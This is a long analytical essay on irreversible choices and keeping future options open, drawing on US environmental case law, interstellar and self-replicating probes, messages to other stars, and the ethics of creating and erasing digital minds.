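Westeren proposes five standards for what we leave to later people. They should have what they need to survive, enough options to make meaningful choices, and enough diversity to pursue very different ideas of a good life. We should also not try to determine what they value, and should steer them as little as possible towards our own tastes when we choose what to preserve. Every choice we make will influence them somewhat, but leaving a wide range of options influences them less than leaving only one.

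These standards can conflict with the needs of people alive now. If we had to do everything possible for the worst-off generation, and some distant generation faced a disaster, everyone before it might have to live like the man in the pit to stockpile supplies. Westeren's *Trusteeship Principle* therefore requires us to make the worst-off generation as autonomous as possible unless this would cost the present generation too much autonomy. The present generation decides how much is too much, which makes it a judge in its own case. Westeren wants it to decide as a trustee would, and thinks official representatives of future people would need more than advisory powers.

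Doorn reaches a similar view by asking what justice between generations should distribute. She rejects satisfaction as the measure, for much the same reason as Zwarthoed. If the dam across the North Sea ended the region's bird migrations, later people might never know what they were missing. She argues we should preserve the range of choices open to them, subject to two conditions. Each generation must have enough capacity to deal with a danger, such as a rising sea, but the means of protection must not push other natural systems past the point where anyone can repair or compensate for the damage. The dam might satisfy the first condition but not the second, leaving later generations safe from flooding but with fewer ways to live.

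## How does the law decide that a commitment has closed off alternatives?

No court applies the standards that Westeren and Doorn propose, but since the 1970s American judges have had to decide whether government agencies have kept the ability to choose differently. Two federal statutes use almost the same phrase about this, but the consequences differ.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. As of December 2025, the study, called an *environmental impact statement*, must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. The earlier text covered commitments of resources in general. Read literally, the new wording does not cover a private forest that its owner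 would cut down under a federal permit.

Agencies usually give "irreversible" and "irretrievable" different meanings. New York City's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, a chapter in a study of planning rules for the Bronx, explains that "irreversible" describes "the loss of future options", mainly through the use of resources such as minerals. The US Forest Service uses "irretrievable" for production or use that people forgo for a time. If it turns a wooded slope into a ski run, the timber that would have grown there while the run was open is irretrievable. The decision is still reversible, because the Service could close the run and let the trees grow back. Jones's afternoon of tennis is irretrievable in the same way.

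The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, calls a commitment irreversible if it would destroy or remove a resource, or if renewing the resource would be exorbitantly expensive or take longer than the project's useful life. Oddly, the time test can make the same damage irreversible for a short project but not for a long one. If scrub takes 30 years to grow back, then on that test alone, clearing it is irreversible for a quarry that will operate for 20 years but not for a dam that will last 100.

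NEPA only requires agencies to consider and disclose such commitments. An agency that has properly studied the damage may go ahead and cause it.

### Which alternatives remain?

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is stricter. An agency whose action may harm a protected species has to consult government wildlife experts, who can suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives". During the consultation, Section 7(d) of the Act bars the agency from making any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that has the "effect of foreclosing" such alternatives by preventing people from developing them or carrying them out. The District of Idaho's *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1996), a ruling in a dispute over cattle grazing, quotes this section.

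Suppose an agency is planning a road through a valley where a rare fish lives, and experts may recommend a ridge route instead. If the agency blasts a cutting where both routes begin, nobody can put the rock back, but the ridge route is still available. If it spends its whole budget on steel beams that fit only a bridge in the valley, it can no longer afford the ridge route. Section 7(d) would allow the cutting, provided it didn't itself harm the fish, but would forbid buying the beams, because only the purchase rules out the ridge route, even though it leaves the valley untouched.

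The Act's regulations also limit which alternatives count. An alternative must serve the purpose of the action, be within the agency's powers, be economically and technically feasible, and avoid jeopardising the species. Fifteen slightly different valley routes that would all wipe out the fish therefore do not count. The agency that wants to act may be the first to judge which alternatives its action would foreclose. In the grazing dispute, the Forest Service maintained that section 7(d) let it determine whether to proceed once consultation had begun.

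### Seven hundred leases in Montana

In the 1980s the Bureau of Land Management issued just over 700 oil and gas leases, covering about 1.3 million acres of two national forests in Montana. It prepared no environmental impact statement, reasoning that leasing alone would have no significant effect. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide whether issuing the leases had already committed the government.

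The answer depended on lease clauses, which the Justice Department's brief in *Sun Exploration and Production Company v. Hodel* describes. Fifty-seven leases had a "no surface occupancy" clause covering all their land, and about 500 more had one covering part of it. Under this clause, a company could not use the surface without further specific approval. On the rest of the land, each activity still needed the government's approval, but the government could impose only reasonable conditions consistent with the purpose of the lease. It could tell a company where to put a well, but it couldn't refuse all drilling.

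The court held that leases with the no-surface-occupancy clause were not an irreversible commitment. Leases without the clause were, so they required an impact statement before the government signed them. Signing either kind of lease left the forest undisturbed, but the government could still prohibit surface-disturbing activities only under leases with the clause. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had made the same distinction in 1983. As the National Academies explain, it held that an agency could postpone its review until after leasing only if the agency kept complete power to prevent activities that disturb the surface.

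The government objected that nobody could predict at the leasing stage where companies would drill, or how much. The court replied that the government could deal with this uncertainty by selling no-surface-occupancy leases. This is a good answer, and it follows the logic of option value, since an agency that knows too little to decide can sell the lease and keep the right to decide later. The trial judge, however, had thought the clause was a way around the spirit of NEPA. The Ninth Circuit addressed part of this concern in a related case. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), agencies must consider not leasing at all, even when the leases don't require an impact statement.

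The part of *Conner* about endangered species is harder to reconcile with this. Every lease let the government forbid any activity likely to jeopardise a protected species, which seems to be the same kind of veto that had saved the other leases. Yet the majority held that the clause was no substitute for a biological study of everything from leasing to the abandonment of the wells. One judge dissented, citing *Village of False Pass v. Clark*, an earlier decision by the same court about offshore oil. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the court found in that case that a lease sale was not an irreversible or irretrievable commitment. The majority replied that the offshore statute divides development into separate stages. This makes some sense, because a veto is more dependable when officials have to decide at a set point whether to use it.

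Courts can also restore an agency's veto after the agency has given it up. The Missoula Current reported that in a later dispute over leases in sage grouse habitat, the Ninth Circuit blocked all surface disturbance while the agency reconsidered its leasing decisions.

### A promise to support a whale hunt

The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, hunted whales for some 1,500 years but stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had almost wiped out the grey whale. When the whales recovered, the tribe wanted to resume hunting. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota on the tribe's behalf. NOAA did not finish its environmental assessment, a shorter study that determines whether an agency needs a full impact statement, until October 1997, four days after it had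 signed a second, similar contract.

The Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) that the assessment came too late. The majority found that NOAA had made an irreversible and irretrievable commitment when it signed the 1996 contract and began carrying it out. If the assessment had then found serious environmental effects, NOAA might have had to break its promise. It could have avoided this by making the promise conditional on the review's outcome. The majority contrasted the contract with a tentative logging schedule that the Forest Service had remained free to change.

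Judge Andrew Kleinfeld argued in dissent that this misapplied *Conner*. Nobody could harpoon a whale until the Commission had approved a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, and the second contract no longer obliged NOAA to issue them. He compared such an early review to booking the hall and paying the band before a couple is engaged. He also feared that officials would stop putting their preferences in writing if judges treated an early preference as evidence of bias.

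Kleinfeld seems right that NOAA could still have refused, but the majority is more persuasive on whether it would have. NOAA warned in its own assessment that any appearance of withdrawing support would probably plunge the tribe into "a difficult controversy with the United States". Like the rulers in act W, NOAA had kept an option that it was unlikely to use.

The judges ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and start its review again, which undid the commitment even though they had called it irreversible. In a further case in 2002, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*, the Ninth Circuit required a full impact statement and told the tribe to follow the procedure in the law protecting marine mammals. The tribe applied for a waiver under that law in 2005. In *Metcalf*, then, "irreversible" seems to have meant something like "firm enough to distort the review".

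### The half-built causeway

In the 1980s Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on uninhabited, 940-acre Sears Island and a causeway to the mainland. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that officials had not properly considered less harmful alternatives, such as adding two berths at an existing port across the water. It asked a judge to stop the work while the court heard the case.

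A judge deciding whether to grant such a *preliminary injunction* has to ask whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that a later victory could not put right. The judge in Maine thought not, because workers could remove the causeway and largely restore the site.

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, rejected this reasoning in the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). As the causeway neared completion, he wrote, workers, businesses and local officials might become more attached to it, and people who had moved to the island might lobby to keep it. If the Sierra Club then won, the court could normally order officials only to prepare and consider a better study, and by then the officials would be much less likely to change their minds. Breyer argued that this harmed the environment and not just a legal procedure, because deciding before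 the facts are known raises the risk of a damaging choice.

He explained this momentum partly by psychology, but it would affect rational officials too. Suppose a terminal costs 100 and would be worth 80 after allowing for the environmental damage, so it shouldn't be built. Once the state has spent 50, however, finishing the terminal costs only another 50 and still yields 80. An honest study at that point would justify finishing it, even though the same study would not have justified starting it. Making the study more objective can't fix this, so it has to be done before construction starts.

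Projects can also keep going when finishing them doesn't pay. In 1976 a judge declined to stop the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, though it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. One factor in the decision was that the project was 80% complete (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976). The Supreme Court stopped the dam two years later, and a federal committee then refused to exempt it from the law. One committee member, the economist Charles Schultze, said the dam was 95% complete and its benefits still didn't justify the cost of finishing it. Congress had the dam finished anyway.

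Breyer sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Maine had to stop building. The court granted the injunction in May 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's note on the later *Sierra Club v. Marsh* ruling (1989).

### Harm that a later court could repair

Maine's side had relied on *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987). In that case, Alaska Native villages tried to stop a sale of offshore oil leases because officials had not followed a statute protecting land used for hunting and fishing. The Ninth Circuit presumed irreparable harm whenever an agency failed to evaluate environmental effects thoroughly. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms in the usual way.

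Breyer replied that the two statutes give courts different powers. The Alaska statute limits what officials may decide, for instance by requiring them to use as little of the protected land as possible. A court that finds a breach can make them change the project, even if they have become attached to it, whereas under NEPA it can only make them reconsider. The same half-built causeway might therefore do reparable harm under the Alaska statute and irreparable harm under NEPA. Whether an act forecloses an alternative depends partly on who will later have the power to require that alternative.

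Not all courts agreed with him. A Justice Department brief in another case reports a claim that the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and nearby states, required evidence of actual or threatened environmental harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Sunstein adds that the harm must be serious as well as irreparable. Judges can also refuse an injunction because stopping the work would do more damage than letting it continue. Section 7(d) does not let an agency weigh harms in this way while it is consulting.

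### The changes of 2025

*Metcalf* relied on regulations that required agencies to begin their environmental review "at the earliest possible time". In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote those regulations, withdrew them and left agencies to follow their own procedures. The statutory phrase about irreversible commitments remained, but the timing rule lost some of its legal basis.

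The same year, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had found that the impact statement did not adequately address the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to defer substantially to agencies and holding that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects over which it had no authority.

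This makes it harder to use NEPA against a first step that makes later ones likely. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit stopped the Forest Service from building a logging road until it had studied the timber sales the road would serve, because the road would make logging more likely. That reasoning may well still hold where one agency controls both steps. It is much weaker where private companies would take the later steps, as with the oil wells in Utah.

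The Supreme Court also said in *Seven County* that a flaw in an impact statement need not undo a project's approval unless there is reason to think the agency might decide differently with a better one. In *Marsh*, Breyer treated officials' growing reluctance to reconsider as a reason to step in early, but under *Seven County* that reluctance could become a reason to leave the approval in place. However, the ruling interpreted NEPA and did not change the wording of section 7(d).

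### Without a regulator, a project or a deadline

These cases suggest that a rule about large acts should depend on when the last person able to refuse gives up that power, or becomes very unlikely to use it. That can happen years before anything physical changes. The Montana leases show that people can sometimes take a first step and keep the power to refuse the next one.

But the clause in those leases works because the government owns the forest and can enforce its refusal. If several countries or companies can each act alone, one government's veto protects an option only from the actors that government controls. *Marsh* likewise depends on a court that can order everyone to stop work.

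The law also starts with a defined project. Maine wanted a port, so people could ask whether another site would serve the same purpose. The long reflection is supposed to work out what humanity's purposes should be, so nobody can draw up the equivalent list of reasonable and prudent alternatives until it has done so. Limiting the list to options that serve today's purposes would leave out some of the futures the reflection is meant to keep open.

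Legal reviews are also short. The Endangered Species Act normally allows 90 days for consultation, and since 2023 Congress has generally given agencies two years to complete an impact statement. An agency can usually avoid new commitments for that long, and at the deadline someone has to consider the remaining alternatives and decide. Over several centuries of reflection, people would keep signing contracts, training specialists and building towns around unfinished projects, and no one would have to check by a fixed date what these commitments had together ruled out.

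## Which space launches and replicating probes close off options?

Under the Montana leases, officials could let a company take a first step and still refuse the next one, because they could still control what happened in the forest. A spacecraft can soon be beyond anyone's reach. Its launch removes more or fewer options depending on whether people can bring it back, whether it responds to later instructions, whether it copies itself, and whether it takes something others could have used.

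| What people launch | Can they bring it back? | Will it obey later orders? | Does it multiply? | Does it take what others could use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A crewed base on the Moon | Yes | Probably | No | One site |
| A tiny probe that flies past a star | No | Only minor ones | No | No |
| A self-replicating probe with a receiver | No | Yes, unless something goes wrong | Yes | Possibly whole star systems |
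| A capsule of microbes for another planet | No | No | Yes | Possibly a planet |
| A radio message to another star | No | No | No | No |

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Nobody could turn the probes round, but launching them would take away almost none of people's options except that of not launching, much as having a wisdom tooth out is permanent but rules out little. A capsule of microbes could be just as small but have far larger effects.

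### Catching up with a probe

Suppose a probe leaves Earth at a constant speed of *v* times the speed of light. People change their minds *T* years later and radio an order to stop. After *t* years by clocks on Earth, the probe has travelled *vt* light-years and the order has travelled *t* − *T*. The order catches up when these distances are equal, at

*t* = *T* / (1 − *v*).

An order sent one year after launch takes 41 days to reach a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, a year at half the speed of light, and 99 years at 0.99 of the speed of light. In the last case the probe's reply takes another 99 years, so the senders don't learn whether the order worked until 199 years after launch. A ship that left a year after that probe and travelled at 0.995 of the speed of light would also need until year 199 just to catch it, and a ship no faster than the probe would never catch it.

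Many probes would reach their destination long before then. If the destination is *d* light-years away, the probe takes *d*/*v* years to get there and an order takes *d* years. People therefore have *d*/*v* − *d* years after the launch in which to send an order that arrives no later than the probe does. For a probe at 0.99 of the speed of light, this gives:

| Destination | Distance in light-years | Probe arrives after | Time left to send an order |
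| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nearby star | 10 | 10.1 years | 37 days |
| A star across the Milky Way | 50,000 | 50,505 years | 505 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.53 million years | 25,000 years |

People could send a probe to Andromeda, reflect for about as long as MacAskill imagines, and still tell it what to do when it got there. The longest journeys therefore leave the most time to reconsider, even though nobody can bring the probe home. How the probe can respond to new instructions depends on its fuel. A craft with only enough to stop at its destination can't come back, but it could still fly past if told to.

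These sums leave out the expansion of space, which matters for the most distant galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could settle other galaxies, explains that very distant regions will eventually move apart too fast for any signal or rocket to cross between them. A group that fled fast enough towards the edge of the reachable universe might be impossible to catch by the time anyone worked out which way it had gone.

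### A billion copies

If a probe copies itself, a stop order has to work on every copy. One machine that doubles 30 times becomes about 1.07 billion machines. If one in a million fails to stop, about 1,070 keep copying themselves, and they need only 20 more doublings to pass a billion again. For a 99% chance that every machine stops, the failure rate could be no higher than about one in 107 billion.

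How quickly replicating probes become unmanageable depends on how long each doubling takes. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a probe, designed by the engineer Robert Freitas in 1980, that would need 500 years to copy itself. With 50-year flights between stars, 30 doublings would take 16,500 years, and people who changed their minds after a thousand years would have two machines to deal with. If the machines doubled every year, people would have only 30 years to change their minds before there were a billion.

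Faulty copying could prevent machines from following instructions. Science Frontiers reports that letters to *Physics Today* in 1982 raised the possibility that radiation in space would alter such machines' programs and therefore their objectives. The standard remedy for random damage is to store the same information several times. Suppose each machine holds three copies of the stop instruction and follows the version that at least two of them share. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, at least two will be corrupted in about three machines per trillion. The expected number of machines among the billion that fail to follow the instruction falls from 1,070 to about 0.003.

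Ellery discusses error-correcting codes in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022). He also considers kill switches that cut off centrally supplied materials, but accepts that these would not work on an interstellar probe. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) claims that engineers could eliminate mutation entirely. This may be nearly true of random errors, but error correction also preserves any mistakes in the machine's original instructions, so storing three copies of a badly written stop instruction would not make the machine safer.

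A limit on copying works without anyone sending an order. Ellery's design imitates telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine carries a row of blank memory cells and physically removes one before it makes a copy, which inherits the shortened row. When the row runs out, copying stops. If each machine makes two others per generation, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines. Ellery thinks 24 generations would be enough to colonise the galaxy, which by his formula would produce about 282 billion machines.

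The weak point in Ellery's design is a second counter, which must stop each machine at two offspring per generation. If the counter fails, the machine could copy itself without limit, much as cancer cells do when they rebuild their telomeres. As a further safeguard, he would store a computer virus that disables a machine's neural networks if the machine begins a third copy. An editorial in the same journal, *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), acknowledges that protection against runaway copying needs several layers that engineers have yet to explore.

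A low limit on doublings makes a faulty counter less likely because fewer machines are built. After ten doublings there are only 1,024 machines, so if one counter in a million is faulty, the chance that any of them is faulty is about one in a thousand. A low limit also lets the people launching the probe estimate in advance how many star systems it could affect if the limit holds. But if the limit fails in even one machine, that machine may pass the fault on to all its descendants.

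To avoid long chains of copies, Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes from one place directly to millions of galaxies. Each would then send others to the stars around it, so every probe would be within about two generations of the original design. Errors would have fewer chances to build up, and the launchers could more easily keep control of the whole project. That control is reassuring only if the launchers should have it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming and make it unchangeable.

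### Would anyone build them?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that any intelligent civilisation would see the danger of self-replicating probes and decide not to build them. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that extraterrestrials don't exist because otherwise their probes would already be here. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman compared such probes to viruses. Spreading unchecked, the probes would consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger their makers and any species they met.

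Their figures assumed much faster copying than Tipler's did, but there are reasons to expect copying to be slow or to stop. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect that a replicator would probably wear out after a finite number of copies, or that its makers might divert it to other work. Marinko (2026), writing as a metallurgist in *What the Comments Taught Me*, argues that industrial processing limits these probes more than physics does. A machine that lands on an asteroid has to turn rock into usable parts before it can copy itself. If Marinko is right, launching a replicator might remove few options for a long time, because the machine would spend centuries trying to build the factory it needs.

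The other half of the argument, that every civilisation would hold back, is harder to accept. Armstrong and Sandberg object to explanations that need every group to share the same motives. They expect that even among humans, some space enthusiasts, some religious groups and some utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe would launch if they could. Sagan and Newman give good reasons not to release replicators, but these reasons don't show that nobody will.

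A launch by any one group could be enough to close off options. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model by the astronomer David Kipping. Its key quantities are the rate at which galaxies become "infected" with probes, the probes' speed and the date they first appear. These do not include a rate at which galaxies recover, which matches the assumption in most of this literature that a settled galaxy stays settled.

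### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the resources needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach. In their scenario, people dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new collector supplies energy for building more, so the planet is gone in about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket for slowing down.

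| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |

These times assume that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight and that the launchers waste half of the energy they receive. With 500-tonne replicators, the times would range from several centuries to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, probes might have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies. Nobody has built any of the main parts, so the figures are estimates of what known physics seems to allow.

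For now, energy is a serious obstacle to launches. One fusion probe would need about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules at the launcher, or roughly three years of the world's present energy use. The swarm would collect that much in 14 millionths of a second, so any group with a tiny share of its energy could launch a probe. Preserving the options that a launch would remove would then require everybody's agreement, or someone with the power to stop those who disagreed.

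That power might itself require a launch. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand as fast as possible to claim resources. A dominant group could also expand to prevent others from escaping. In the earlier paper, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that such a group would have to cover most of the universe with "police probes", even if it had no other use for the universe. These probes would be as hard to recall as the ones they were meant to stop.

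### Do first claims last?

Unlike a probe that only lands on an asteroid to refuel, one that occupies a star system and keeps others out takes a great deal from everyone else. How long that loss lasts depends on whether latecomers could dislodge the probe. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that star systems may be *defence-dominant*, meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. If so, the first owners could in principle keep their systems indefinitely. Even if they sold some or gave them away, the original distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

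The loss then begins with the rule for dividing the stars. If whoever arrives first keeps a system, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will stay powerful. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill adds that even a carefully designed procedure could lock in a bad result if its principles were mistaken. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it would be hard to enforce 10 light-years away.

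Military writers disagree about which side space favours. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whoever seizes the initiative by attacking, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. It addresses rivalry between states, where deterrence and arms control can still help. An attack on another star would differ because the attackers would have to cross light-years of empty space to reach defenders with a whole system's resources.

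However, the same arithmetic that makes a launch hard to recall gives attackers one advantage. If they fired a projectile at 0.99 of the speed of light from 10 light-years away, the defenders would see the launch only 37 days before it hit. Settlements scattered around a star would be much harder to destroy than a single planet, which might be an easy target. Nobody has fought such a war, so the claim that first owners will keep their star systems is a forecast. If it is wrong, people who lost their share could perhaps regain it, but only by fighting.

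### Probes that wait for instructions

MacAskill mentions that a small craft could carry an artificial general intelligence and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array "to receive further instructions". This suggests that people could launch a probe first and decide later what it should do. They would have 25,000 years to decide before a probe reached Andromeda, and longer if it waited there. Such a launch resembles a Montana lease with a no-surface-occupancy clause, since the holder has a place but needs permission to use it.

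Whether launching replicating probes closes off options depends heavily on what a probe does when it receives no signal. Suppose a billion probes are built to keep going until ordered to stop, and one in a million has a broken receiver. About 1,000 probes would then carry on after the order. If every probe instead stayed idle until it received permission, those with broken receivers would do nothing. Requiring permission therefore makes the most common kind of breakdown harmless, though a forged message or a fault in the waiting program could still start a probe.

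People at home would also have to still be able to give permission. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* stresses that interstellar missions need effective management across generations because the journeys take so long. For Andromeda, somebody would have to guard the codes and keep a transmitter working for far longer than any government has lasted. If the codes were lost, the idle probes might hold their sites forever without anyone being able to use them.

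Even if all this worked, it would preserve options only for whoever held the codes. Suppose one country sends waiting probes to every nearby star, with orders to keep others out. Its leaders can still choose almost any future for those stars, but everyone else has lost the chance to settle them. The same thing happened in act W, where the rulers kept all six futures and their subjects lost their say. Requiring several independent parties to sign each instruction could avoid this. Any of them could then block a use that the others wanted, so they would need to agree before the launch on how to settle disputes.

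A launch on these terms could keep more options open than staying at home if distant resources are becoming unreachable in the meantime. It would still be a significant step, because people would have to agree on who may give the probes instructions before the first one left. A single group that launched alone would make that decision for everyone.

### The edge of the solar system

Peppiatt wrote the book *The Case Against The Stars* as part of an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. In it, he argues that people should postpone an act if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of a catastrophe that nobody can yet reliably prevent, and can be delayed without giving up comparable benefits. He thinks that founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies and seeding distant planets with life both meet these conditions. His argument does not cover settlement within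 the solar system, which people may be able to govern more reliably.

Distance is a good reason to draw a line there. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune, but more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri. Inspectors could visit a settlement on Mars within a year or so. If the settlement broke an agreement, governments on Earth could cut off its supplies, at least until it could support itself.

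The line also restricts much less than a general ban would. One author quoted in The Space Review would limit all new space activity in the short to medium term to scientific work that governments run jointly. The reviewer calls this unrealistic and objects that it would probably rule out uses such as communications and navigation. Peppiatt's argument would not restrict satellites.

An interstellar launch would still depend on industry built inside the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme begins with a small solar array on Mercury and goes on to take the planet apart, and Ellery is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon that he thinks people could later send to the stars. Somebody could spend decades building such an industry without sending anything out of the solar system, and by then a launch might be cheap and hard to prevent. Losing Mercury would also be a large loss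 in itself. A rule on interstellar launches therefore needs some control over what people build inside the solar system.

Peppiatt's test is also about catastrophe, which isn't the same as losing options. A launch that claimed every nearby star for one group would pass the test if the group could reliably prevent disaster. Under a test for foreclosure, that launch would have to wait until the others had agreed to it.

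Independent colonies are also a problem because any one of them might be able to release destructive replicators. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a post from June 2025, takes this worry from the novelist Charlie Stross. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing such replicators. Over 10,000 years, the expected number of releases is ten, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The post suggests that effective government may have to be in place before interstellar settlement begins. If so, the first few colonies could remove the option people on Earth still have of preventing such a release everywhere at once.

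### Seeding other planets

Deliberately sending microbes to start life elsewhere is called *directed panspermia*. In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Ornstein noted that Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel had proposed sending microorganisms, whereas Tipler proposed machines. Microbes are far easier to obtain than von Neumann probes. One gram of *E. coli* would contain about two trillion bacteria, based on the mass Armstrong and Sandberg give for the bacterium.

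Microbes also lack the safeguards that engineers might give a machine. They can't receive instructions, they don't stop after a set number of copies, and they adapt to new conditions by mutating. If they took hold on a lifeless planet, people could no longer choose to keep it lifeless. If the planet already had life, people might lose the chance to study that life undisturbed, and the microbes might wipe it out. Peppiatt is more concerned about the suffering that evolution could eventually produce there.

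That suffering might not begin for billions of years, since animals appeared on Earth some three billion years after the first microbes. Later generations would have ample time to send a ship after the capsule. But they would have to sterilise an entire planet, including any microbes deep in its rocks, and might decide that destroying a living world was worse than leaving it alone. Seeding a planet is therefore irreversible in practice, though perhaps not in principle, and it gives people on Earth very little in return for the options it removes.

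### Messages to the stars

Nobody can recall a radio message sent to another star, and a correction sent a year later will arrive a year after the original. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short coded picture towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, so a reply would take at least 50,000 years to arrive. The picture doesn't multiply or claim territory, so if nobody receives it, people have lost only the option of never having sent it.

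Armstrong and Sandberg's work gives another reason to think that messages foreclose few options. If an old civilisation could easily place probes around every star, one that wanted to find Earth would probably have found it already. Supporters of sending messages argue more simply that Earth's atmosphere and its television and radar signals already reveal it.

Opponents reply that a focused message is much easier to detect than stray television signals, and that nobody knows who is listening. The message might give a hostile civilisation its first reason to look at Earth. Even friendly listeners would form an impression of humanity from what a few astronomers chose to include. People would lose the option of staying hidden, or of deciding together what to disclose first, and could lose nearly every other option if the listeners attacked.

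How much a message into space forecloses depends on whether aliens exist, which nobody knows, whereas a replicator that occupies a star system takes it from others even if there are no aliens. The case for delaying messages holds even if the danger is unlikely, because a message sent in 500 years would serve most purposes as well as one sent today. The main exception is the sender's wish to hear a reply herself. If she sends a message to a star 10 light-years away, she could hear an answer after 20 years, but she wouldn't live to hear one if she had to wait for the end of a long reflection before sending it.

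## What does creating a new mind make impossible to undo?

Unlike a fast probe, which can be beyond recall within weeks of its launch, a *digital mind* (a mind that runs on a computer) might never leave the building, and its makers could erase it with a single command. The only obstacle may be that erasing it might amount to killing someone.

Suppose a laboratory starts a digital mind called Ines on Monday and regrets it on Tuesday. If the staff erase her, the computer's memory will be exactly as it was on Sunday. They have the information they need, erasing her costs almost nothing, and they don't have to persuade anyone. Relative reachability would record no loss from creating her, because the machine can return to its earlier state.

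On Sunday, there was nobody for the laboratory to wrong. By Tuesday evening, a person had lived for a day and the staff had killed her. Erasing her restored the computer but not the earlier situation, and it may have been a worse act than creating her. Parents also can't return to the earlier situation once a child is born.

MinibearRex (2013) summarises the 2008 essay *Can't Unbirth a Child*, which advises people who have more power than they probably should to avoid acts they can't undo, such as creating a sentient being. The advice makes sense because people who build a non-sentient machine first can still build a sentient one later, but if they start with the sentient one, they can't get rid of it without doing something to a being that can feel.

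The laboratory can still erase Ines, but only by doing serious wrong. A measure of foreclosure meant to guide conscientious people should therefore not count such options as open. Awkwardly, the loss then depends on who is in charge later. Nobody can recall a probe that has travelled too far, but only people who accept the moral objection will refrain from erasing Ines because of it, so a callous new director could still do so.

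### If nobody knows whether she is someone

All this assumes that Ines has *moral status*, meaning that her interests matter for her own sake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips. This principle would give some machines moral status. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that we would probably owe such beings something extra if we had created them.

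The argument also assumes that ending Ines's existence would wrong her. If she could feel pain but had no plans and no conception of a future, torturing her would be wrong, but erasing her painlessly might not be. Shulman and Bostrom mention two possible reasons to object anyway. Death may be bad in itself, or dying young may be a great deprivation for someone who could have lived for a very long time. If companies treat digital minds as they now treat software, Shulman and Bostrom expect them to constantly erase old versions to make room for new ones.

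Others deny that Ines could have any status. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) describes AI systems as "internally hollow" and warns that treating them as conscious would upset existing politics and ethics. If that is right, erasing Ines is like erasing a spreadsheet, and creating her was fully reversible. Erasing her might still become hard, because users who had grown fond of her could campaign to save her, and a legislature that wrongly believed she had status could make erasing her a crime.

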